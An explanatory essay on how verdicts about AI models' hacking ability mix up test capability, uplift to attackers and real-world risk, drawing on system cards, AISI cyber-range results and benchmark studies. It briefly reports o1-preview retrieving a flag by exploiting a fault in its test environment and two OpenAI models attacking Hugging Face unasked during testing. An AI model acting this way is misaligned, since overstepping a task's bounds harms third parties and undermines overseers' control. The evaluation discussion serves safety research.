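# Absolute capability, marginal uplift and operational risk in verdicts on AI hacking

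## Three questions behind a cyber verdict

A cyber verdict is a published judgement on how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can hack computer systems, or on how dangerous that ability is. The large AI developers publish verdicts with their major models, as do government institutes, academics and security firms with their own assessments. Many verdicts are summed up in a single word, "Low" or "High", and they often seem to contradict one another or what people have watched the same model do. Often the people involved are judging different things. They may be asking what a model can do in a test, what it adds to the tools and people an attacker already has, or how much real harm would follow from its use, and the answers can differ.

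On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published the system card (a developer's report on a model, including its safety test results) for o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) scored the model "Low" for cybersecurity because it did not "sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities". The same report described how the model had obtained the answer to a hacking exercise by a route the testers had not planned, which journalists reported as a breakout.

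### The tests behind the "Low"

In OpenAI's reason, as in computer security generally, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate achievements, and a test may cover only one. For example, ExploitBench, a benchmark that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given the vulnerability.

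OpenAI tested o1-preview on both skills together with capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition hacking puzzles where the player attacks a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden text string, the flag. OpenAI chose over a hundred of them at high-school, collegiate and professional level, gave the model a standard set of security tools, and allowed it 12 attempts at each. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%.

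OpenAI gave two reasons why a model could fail every collegiate challenge yet solve some professional ones. The professional set was much larger and more varied, and most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. OpenAI also left the high-school results out of its risk evaluations, so the highest score, which had also risen the most in percentage points, did not affect the rating. The professional score nearly tripled between the near-final and final versions, but the rating did not change.

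The flag episode came from the same round of testing. In one attempt at one challenge, a bug kept the target system from starting, and the model got the flag anyway by using a fault in the test setup.

These scores are all out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These may not be the same challenges o1-preview faced. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps.

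### Capability, uplift and risk

Absolute capability is how often a model succeeds at stated hacking tasks under stated test conditions. The 7.3% for o1-preview measures absolute capability, so it would be the same however many people could solve the same challenges.

Marginal uplift is how much better a given attacker does with the model than with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the attacker would have without the model, such as existing tools, web search, an earlier or openly available model, or skilled colleagues. Uplift therefore depends on both the attacker and the baseline, and the same model may help a beginner a great deal but an expert very little.

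Operational risk is the expected real-world harm from attacks, or how often they would happen and succeed multiplied by how bad they would be. It depends on the model, but also on who wants to attack whom, how quickly victims repair their software, and what safeguards are in place. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from a released model.

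A model can rate high on any one of the three and low on another. It might solve nine in ten puzzles but add nothing for anyone who has a free tool that solves the same ones. Another model might finish no puzzle unaided and still save a professional half a day's work. A small uplift to a very large number of petty criminals could do more damage than a large uplift to a handful of people with no motive to use it.

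### What OpenAI was rating

The "Low" was mainly a judgement about uplift. The scale came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which first set out how the company would track catastrophic risks from its models. It had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Such levels work as thresholds, which are capability levels written into a developer's safety framework that trigger extra safeguards. In this framework, they could also block a release. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would deploy only models rated Medium or below, and would continue developing only those rated High or below.

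A model reached Medium for cybersecurity if it raised the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations by a set factor. OpenAI's example was a more than twofold time saving on key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack. A model was Low if it was useful only for work other than programming, such as translation, or not useful at all, and if it could not meaningfully carry out parts of an operation itself. The Medium threshold, which o1-preview did not reach, therefore depended on how much more human operators could get done with the model's help.

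The higher levels of the same scale measured something different. High and Critical depended mostly on what a model with tools could do without human intervention. One way to reach Critical was to find zero-days of every severity in all software projects and build working exploits for them. (A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.) This is a standard of absolute capability, and OpenAI considered what attackers could already do only in its reasons for setting the threshold there. The framework also called all four levels "risk levels" and said "low" meant that the category of risk was not yet a significant problem, which is a claim about harm. A reader could therefore have found support in the text for taking o1-preview's "Low" rating as a statement about absolute capability, marginal uplift or operational risk. OpenAI has since replaced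 this version of the framework.

OpenAI also based its rating of uplift on evidence about capability. The cybersecurity part of the card reports no trial in which people hacked with and without the model, and no timings of operators. The model solved few of these challenges alone, and OpenAI concluded from this that the model would not much help people who attack real systems.

That inference is partly reasonable. A model that fails every collegiate exercise in 12 attempts is a poor substitute for a professional, and substitution was one of OpenAI's worries. But the framework's Medium level also covered speeding a professional up, and solo scores are a weak guide to that. OpenAI itself noted that the o1 models often had good insights but executed them badly, which is the sort of weakness a skilled human partner can make up for. METR, a research nonprofit that tested the models for OpenAI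 on general computer tasks, found them better than public models at giving advice and making sensible plans, even where they struggled to use tools on their own.

METR had access to the finished o1-preview for about a week, and it believed its capability results understated what the model could do with more computing power or a little further training. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, budget and repeated tries, to get a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the testing more than the model's ability.

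The "Low" rating was probably still right for September 2024, if only because halving the time professionals need is a high bar. But it had a weaker basis than the word suggests. The rating did not depend on safeguards, since OpenAI gave the same one to versions without the additional safety training that went into the launch models.

### What the headlines were about

The press coverage concerned a single instance of absolute capability. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* quoted OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer, who wrote that the model "broke out of its host VM" (the virtual machine on which the test ran). ZME Science described the model "hacking out of its environment" and asked what such a system might do in less controlled places. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* accurately reported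 both the low cybersecurity score and the flag episode.

One success in one attempt does not establish a success rate, so it is weak evidence even about capability. It provides almost no evidence about uplift, since a person with ordinary administrator's skills could have used the same fault. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected of such models. Nobody outside the test was affected, and OpenAI wrote that the security of its test system did not depend on the barrier in question.

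ZME Science worried about what a model will do unasked, which none of the three questions quite captures. OpenAI shared a little of this worry, writing that the episode had elements of "power seeking" because the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal. By July 2026 there was a real case. OpenAI said that two of its models, given a hacking challenge during pre-release testing, had attacked the company Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) recounted. A tendency to act unasked can add to operational risk without any human attacker, and so without any uplift to one.

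### Who issues the verdicts

Which question a body can answer depends largely on what it can observe. Developers can test a model before anyone else and without its safeguards, but they rate it against thresholds they wrote themselves and have a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI's "Low" rating came from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The company has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", and in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for a newer model.

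Government institutes mostly test capability. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) explains that AISI dates from 2023 and often gets access to models before launch. AISI sometimes works with its American counterpart, CAISI. Both institutes tested a version of the full o1 model before its release in December 2024, but OpenAI (2024) left their results out of the system card. Academic groups contribute benchmarks and controlled experiments, some of which compare people with and without a model. Security firms see actual attacks on their customers, so their evidence is closer to harm than any test result, but they also sell defences against those attacks.

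National cyber security agencies judge harm across a whole country. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. An earlier NCSC assessment judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the two years to 2025, though unevenly. OpenAI's "Low" rating for o1-preview falls inside that period but does not conflict with the NCSC's assessment. The NCSC was judging all AI tools together, and it saw uplift in reconnaissance and in social engineering (tricking people). OpenAI was judging one model, on a scale whose lowest level allowed for help with translation and with sifting confidential documents, so a model could help a fraudster write better emails and still be rated Low.

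By December 2026 the British agencies were fairly careful to keep the questions separate. AISI tested capability on its cyber range, with the models' safeguards disabled and no human defenders on the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) pointed out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result did not establish uplift. On harm, AISI wrote that an attacker would still have to get into a network first and then avoid or outpace its defenders (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

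The same day, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He did not accept the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his remark that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

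## Absolute capability: what the model can do in a test

Absolute capability is a model's success rate on stated tasks under stated conditions, and it does not depend on who the attacker or victim is. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a research review, similarly defines a model as cyber-capable if it can perform offensive security tasks when connected to tools, regardless of how anyone intends to use it or what harm follows.

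People often quote a score without its conditions, although a change in one of them can move the score a long way.

### What a score has to state

A reader needs at least six facts to interpret a score:

- The task set. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", where a human would typically need ten or more years' experience. Only eight of the 70 tasks behind the scores in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* are at expert level, so an average over all 70 says little about them.
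- The tools. A model that can only write text will do worse than one that can run commands. For one simulated network, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI used a standard agent program (software that lets a model act, see the result and act again) with Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools.
- The budget, in money or in tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks, 50 million in some tests of the harder ones, and up to 100 million on a simulated network.
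- The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average over all of them or the share of tasks solved at least once.
- The hints. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known vulnerabilities when it had the published description of each one, and 7% without.
- The safeguards. A refusal looks like a failure in the results unless testers allow for it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and AISI had to repeat them.

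AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives an example of a full statement. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, so long as they resemble AISI's own. The 16 minutes describes how difficult the tasks are. It is not a measure of uplift, because AISI did not measure how much faster a person works with the model in that test.

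### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At 30% per try, ten tries give about a 97% chance of at least one success. At 1% per try, a hundred tries give a 63% chance, and about 300 give a 95% chance.

The same assumption gives the expected cost. Let E be the average number of tries up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one try and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If each try costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p.

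Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. Irregular is a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimates this cost by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. In one of its own challenges, a leading model solved a cryptography problem in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. The model solved a harder-sounding challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a publicly known flaw, in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The model succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost more than four times as much.

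Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many criminals could afford to spend that much. This is largely reasonable. Unlike a person who fails an exam 98 times in 100, who probably lacks the skill, a model with the same record may have the skill but use it unreliably, and someone can run it again overnight. But the cost is an average, so an attacker who budgets exactly the expected $224 for the first challenge will still fail a little over a third of the time.

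A cost per success is still a measure of absolute capability. Whether $224 is cheap depends on what the attacker would otherwise have paid for the same result. The cost also varies with time and with the attacker. Irregular points out that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, that a well-organised attacker could spend less than the testers, and that an unskilled one who cannot rebuild the testers' setup would spend more.

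### When the tries are not independent

The formula breaks down in at least three situations, and all of them make repetition less useful than it appears.

A failed attack on a live system can alert its defenders, who may then close the route. Irregular accepts that its measure is a poor fit for a state-backed group going after one sensitive network, which needs a high chance of success in very few attempts and gains little from a low cost per attempt. The measure works best for attackers who go after many poorly defended systems and lose nothing by failing on most of them.

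An attempt may leave traces that affect the next one. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, an account of research at Princeton University, Wei distinguishes test environments where the effects of earlier actions persist from those that reset each time. The risk differed considerably between the two, and Wei recommends assessing them separately. A benchmark that resets after every failure is designed so that attempts are nearly independent, unlike attempts on a real network.

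The third problem is that the formula applies to one task at a time, so using the average score for a whole benchmark will usually give too high an answer. For example, two models could each score 30% on ten challenges. The first has a 30% chance of solving any challenge on each try. The second always solves the same three challenges and never solves the other seven. After ten tries at each challenge, the first will have solved nearly all of them, and the second will still have solved only three.

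### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, running an operation

The phrase "can hack" covers several skills, and a model may be much better at some than others. These include finding a flaw, exploiting a known one, and carrying out a full operation, which combines many such steps, from getting oriented in a network to reaching the attacker's goal.

The GPT-4 experiment shows how much harder it can be for a model to find and exploit a flaw than to exploit one that has been described to it. GPT-4 is an old model and the gap has surely changed since, but anyone who took its 87% score with descriptions for a discovery rate would be badly misled.

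ExploitGym (a different benchmark from ExploitBench) tests exploitation alone. Agents receive an input that already triggers a flaw and must develop it into a working exploit. The flaws come from ordinary programs, from the V8 engine that runs web code in browsers, and from the core of the Linux operating system. Siddik reports that, in their strongest configurations, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 cases (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Both of its success rates measure hacking ability, but they differ because the tasks, budgets and criteria for success differ, and Siddik warns against putting such benchmarks on a common scale.

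Operations are harder than single tasks because each step is another chance to fail. If an attack had 32 steps and a model completed each one 95% of the time with no retries, it would finish the attack 19% of the time. In real attempts a model can often retry a step, but errors also accumulate in ways that single tasks don't reveal. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse networks well but fail when they must put such tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular therefore tests at three levels: single tasks, paths of several steps, and campaigns, which have many possible routes and require the model to cope with uncertainty.

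If a model passes tests of single tasks but fails the whole operation, as Irregular describes, its single-task scores make it look more dangerous than it is. Irregular claims the opposite, that these tests underestimate operational risk because they conceal such failures.

### The UK's simulated networks

The fullest public evidence on whole operations comes from AISI. Its best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

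AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete solution. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, and in December it reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI has published the following completions.

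| Range | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
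| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the 97% chance of success within ten tries could be as low as 50% or very close to certainty. The rise from 3 to 6 is also weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap of that size more than one time in ten. The evidence is stronger when Cooling Tower is included, since the first checkpoint never finished that range.

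Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A failure on this test is easy to misread. The first checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network, so its score of zero gave almost no information about its skill with industrial systems, as AISI noted at the time.

AISI also notes that the first two ranges were easier than real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often run, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

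Zero Energy was meant to address part of this. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so a model has to work out its own attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, and its median run took about 15 hours. Mathur gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model failed a completed run, so these are also roughly the expected costs per success, although twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

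AISI mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, though no login credentials, so they began, in effect, as an intruder already inside the network. The twelve out of twelve result therefore applies only to moving around a network after a break-in. AISI plans two versions of the next range, one starting outside the network and one inside, which should test breaking in and moving around separately.

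### Elicitation

The same model can score very differently depending on how hard the testers try. In the 2025 Princeton research that Wei describes, the team tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small amount of computing. Eight hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip for AI, cost less than $36 and raised the agent's success rate on a public set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to where it started. A 40% relative gain would take an agent from solving half the challenges to solving about 70%.

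The researchers tried five methods: running the same task repeatedly, allowing more steps per attempt, revising the instructions after failures, further training the model on its own successes, and changing how the agent organises its work. Revising the instructions had the most potential in their tests. Wei thinks hacking is especially open to this kind of improvement because an exploit either works or fails, so an attacker always knows which changes helped.

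The result comes from one set of puzzles and an old agent, so 40% is not a reliable correction factor for current models. But it shows that a score from a single default setup may miss abilities that almost anyone could get from the model.

Good elicitation may now depend less on scaffolds (the programs built around a model to give it tools and break its work into parts) and more on token budgets. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds added almost 40% to success rates in software engineering in late 2024, but that the difference later began to shrink. AISI also found that performance on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens and that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. A tester with a fixed, modest budget is therefore likely to underestimate the newest models' capabilities most.

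AISI deliberately caps short tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that the cap leads it to underestimate what they can do. This method is sensible for measuring a trend but poor for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and a reader who finds the result in a news story can't tell which purpose it was for.

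### When a test runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near 100% on it. It can then no longer rank them or show how far their ability extends beyond what it tests.

AISI's short tasks are already too easy to measure the limits of the best models. The longest would take a human expert about 12 hours, and six of them take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Without the cap, the best models fail so rarely that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend, but AISI could not say whether the pace had changed, partly because it had no tasks hard enough to show it.

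Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly saturated even the firm's hard task-based tests, while no model had yet solved any of the realistic scenarios in its new suite. A suite that every model fails is also uninformative, because it cannot distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that doesn't come close.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but a generation later the two Astra models solved it in every run they completed. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the models solved it "the first time we used it". AISI told readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' general ability, since a perfect score doesn't show the limit of that ability. It is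 less clear that it holds for the task as AISI designed it, because the extra access at the start made that task easier.

### What follows from a high or a low score

A high score does not imply uplift. AISI's July 2026 comparison included tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so anyone who already had GLM-5.2 would have paid more to use Opus 4.6 on those tasks and gained nothing. The result might well be different on harder tasks, so uplift has to be assessed for a particular attacker and a particular job.

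A high score also does not imply harm. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy, and nobody was monitoring the network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC sees no evidence in the results that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who monitor a network for intruders. AISI did not test this, so the results are not evidence either way.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because testers may have stopped too early, withheld useful tools or left the model's refusals on. Irregular suggests that evaluators who report a zero should say how much they spent, since failing after $10,000 of attempts is very different from giving up after $2. Opus 4.6, for example, never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $85, so all ten cost at most about $850 in tokens. Irregular considers $1,000 within reach of the attackers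 it worries about. The zero is therefore decent evidence that Opus 4.6 could not complete the task reliably, but rather weak evidence that a patient criminal could not eventually complete it using the model.

Even when testers try hard to draw out a model's full abilities, a score of zero applies only to the task they tested and to the model working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, but OpenAI still rates it "High" for cybersecurity.

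## Marginal uplift: what the model adds, and compared with what

Marginal uplift can be written as a subtraction: the success rate of a given attacker with the model, minus the success rate of the same attacker with only the stated baseline. If a is the attacker, M the model and B the baseline, then

U = P(a succeeds with B and M) − P(a succeeds with B).

Both sides of the comparison include the baseline because an attacker who gets a new model still has web search and their earlier tools. The tasks and the time allowed must also match. Claiming that "the model gives 20 points of uplift" without stating the attacker and the baseline is incomplete, just as reporting a score without its budget is.

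The direct way to measure U is to randomly choose which people in a group of similar people get the model, then give everyone the same tasks. The research organisation RAND ran such a trial, which the next section covers. Most verdicts rely on less direct methods, usually a judgement about what a model's score when working alone would mean for a human user.

### One model, four uplifts

Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks alone. Testers then give the same tasks to three kinds of people, and to novices who already had last year's model. All the figures are invented.

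| Attacker | Baseline | With baseline | With new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Ordinary tools | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 |
| Technical user | Ordinary tools | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 2.25 |
| Novice | Ordinary tools | 2% | 58% | 56 points | 29 |
| Novice | Last year's model | 55% | 58% | 3 points | 1.05 |

A reader could correctly report hardly any uplift from the first row alone, or enormous uplift from the third alone. The developer could also truthfully report hardly any uplift for novices by citing the fourth row. The number in the first row is small because the expert had little left to gain, while the one in the fourth is small because last year's model had already supplied most of the large gain available to the novice.

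The model's solo score of 60% does not predict any of these uplifts. The novice's success rate with the model is close to that score, because a novice has few ideas and mostly passes the work to the model. The technical user does worse with the model than the model does alone, which can happen when people reject good advice or steer a model towards their own mistaken theory. If the model's successes were independent of the expert's, and the expert recognised every correct answer, the pair would fail only when both failed, so they would succeed 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96% of the time. The actual rate of 92% suggests that the model mostly solves what the expert could solve anyway, or that the expert misses some of its good answers.

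### Differences and ratios

The difference shows how many extra successes to expect. If a thousand novices each try one task, a difference of 56 points means 560 more successes than without the model. The ratio shows how many times the success rate has multiplied, and it can be misleading when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose the novices' 2% baseline came from one success among 50 people. If one more novice had succeeded by chance, the baseline would have been 4% and the ratio would have fallen from 29 to 14.5, while the difference would have fallen only from 56 points to 54. If no novice had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined.

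A ratio can also make a small change look larger when it compares failure rates instead of success rates. The expert's success rate rose from 90% to 92%, a factor of 1.02, but the failure rate fell from 10% to 8%, which is a fifth fewer failures. Anyone who reports uplift as a single ratio should therefore also give the baseline rate.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a ratio of 4.7 could describe a rise from 5% to about 20% or from 50% to about 82%. The article also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect from mid-2025 models on completing multi-stage practical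 work. Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, but uplift measured on one step of an attack may likewise not carry over to the whole attack.

### Uplift in ability and uplift in volume

So far uplift has meant a higher chance of success, but a model can also help an attacker work faster without changing that chance. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish "capability uplift", where better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous.

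Suppose a task used to take the invented expert ten hours and now takes four. In a 40-hour week the expert used to attempt four tasks and complete 3.6 on average, and now attempts ten and completes 9.2. The success rate has risen only 2 percentage points, from 90% to 92%, but the expert completes more than two and a half times as many tasks a week. A test that gives everyone a generous time limit and counts who finishes would miss nearly all of this gain in throughput. The Medium level in OpenAI's first framework, under which o1-preview rated "Low", was based on time saved, so it was a standard of throughput.

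Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that attacks will take fewer resources, especially at stages that used to need months of work or rare expertise. They therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker. For example, if an attack takes 100 hours and the attacker spends 80 of them finding a flaw, a model that halves the other 20 hours saves 10% of the total, while a model that halves the 80 saves 40%. The first model may still look more impressive in a demonstration if it does many different things well.

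To find real bottlenecks, the team drew on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks, along with records of past breaches, and interviewed experts about the relative cost of each stage. They chose seven common types of attack and 50 unpublished challenges that tested the hard stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was highest on operational security (avoiding detection and blame), at 40%, and was 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that AI of that generation mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not yet enable breakthroughs.

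The finding about breakthroughs is well supported for that model, which solved one of the 12 hard challenges and four of the 28 medium ones. The finding about speed has weaker support, because the team proposed comparing how long a task takes with AI against a human baseline but published only solve rates for Gemini, which do not measure time saved. The model also had only 30 commands per challenge, which is few by the standards of later tests. The study is now more useful for its method than for its numbers, since it shows that evaluators need to know where attackers get stuck before they can use a score to judge uplift.

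### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

Marginal uplift is one part of marginal risk, which Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. They contrast it with absolute risk, the total amount. Other parts of marginal risk include how many attackers would use the model and how much damage each successful attack would do.

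The wider idea of comparing a new technology with what already exists is older than modern AI, and both nuclear energy and transport use it. European transport regulation has a principle, known by the French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The comparison works well for trains because the new train replaces the old one, but a new AI model usually adds to an attacker's existing tools.

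In AI, the idea became prominent through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Some people wanted restrictions because criminals could use such models and nobody could withdraw them after release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant quantity was the risk open models added beyond that from closed models and existing technology. Their framework for assessing this covers the threat, the risk that already exists without open models, existing defences, and evidence of added risk, among other things. They found existing research insufficient to estimate the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyber attacks. People on both sides sometimes misquote this lack of evidence as a finding that the risk was low.

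NIST, the US government's standards institute, took up the same approach in its updated guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CSIS asks what additional risk a model creates "compared with the tools an actor already possesses". It pictures an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. A state agency starts with most of the rungs in place and a novice with almost none. AI supplies some of the missing rungs, so the same model can bring one attacker to the gate and leave another far below it.

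### Choosing the baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that evaluators use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Comparing a model with a human expert shows whether it could substitute for one. In the invented example it could not, since the model solves 60% of the tasks and the expert 90%. But a novice who solves 2% of the tasks alone solves 58% with the same model, so a model that performs worse than every expert can still greatly help beginners.

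The other three differ mainly in whether they count earlier AI among the attacker's tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the two approaches "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines. A pre-AI baseline might allow only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

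These baselines suit different decisions. A hospital planning its defences needs the pre-AI figure, or something close to it, because it will face novices who can now succeed 58% of the time, whichever company's model they use. A developer deciding whether to withhold one model needs the post-AI figure, because withholding it would lower novices' success rate from 58% back to 55%.

The post-AI figure is valid only if attackers can use the earlier model. If last year's model is free to download, 55% is a fair baseline and will remain one. If the model is available only through a company's login, with refusals and monitoring that stop most novices, the real baseline is closer to 2%, even if testers did much better with the safeguards off. A developer that compares its model with a rival's scores from tests without safeguards will therefore understate its own model's uplift.

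Head-to-head comparison can also miss the uplift an attacker gets from combining models. Williams and colleagues cite research by Jones and colleagues showing that people can misuse combinations of models that are safe individually. Suppose one model is good at finding flaws and another at building exploits, and each alone completes 20% of attacks from start to finish. Their scores are the same, but an attacker who has the first and then gains the second might complete 50%, an uplift of 30 points. The definition above captures this uplift because the attacker keeps the baseline tools when the new model arrives.

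The 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was partly about this kind of baseline, after researchers reported that small open models could reproduce some of the model's findings. A smaller dispute in 2024 is an earlier example of such an argument.

### GPT-4 and fifteen published vulnerabilities

In April 2024, Fang and colleagues published the experiment behind the 87% figure for GPT-4. They built a GPT-4 agent that could run commands and browse the web, and gave it the published descriptions of 15 already public vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 within five attempts. Older and open models exploited none, and neither did the widely used open-source scanners ZAP and Metasploit. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one.

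Some readers took this as evidence that AI had given attackers a new capability. Critics, including the security researcher Chris Rohlf, replied that exploits for these flaws were already public and that an agent with web access could look them up.

The two sides disagreed about the baseline, so both could accept every number in the experiment. The uplift was 87 points compared with the scanners, but it may have been close to zero compared with a person who can search the web and run a published exploit. The scanners were also a poor baseline because they search for flaws without being told where to look, while GPT-4 had a description of each one. The fairest match for a scanner is GPT-4 without the descriptions, which had one success in 15, against none for the scanners.

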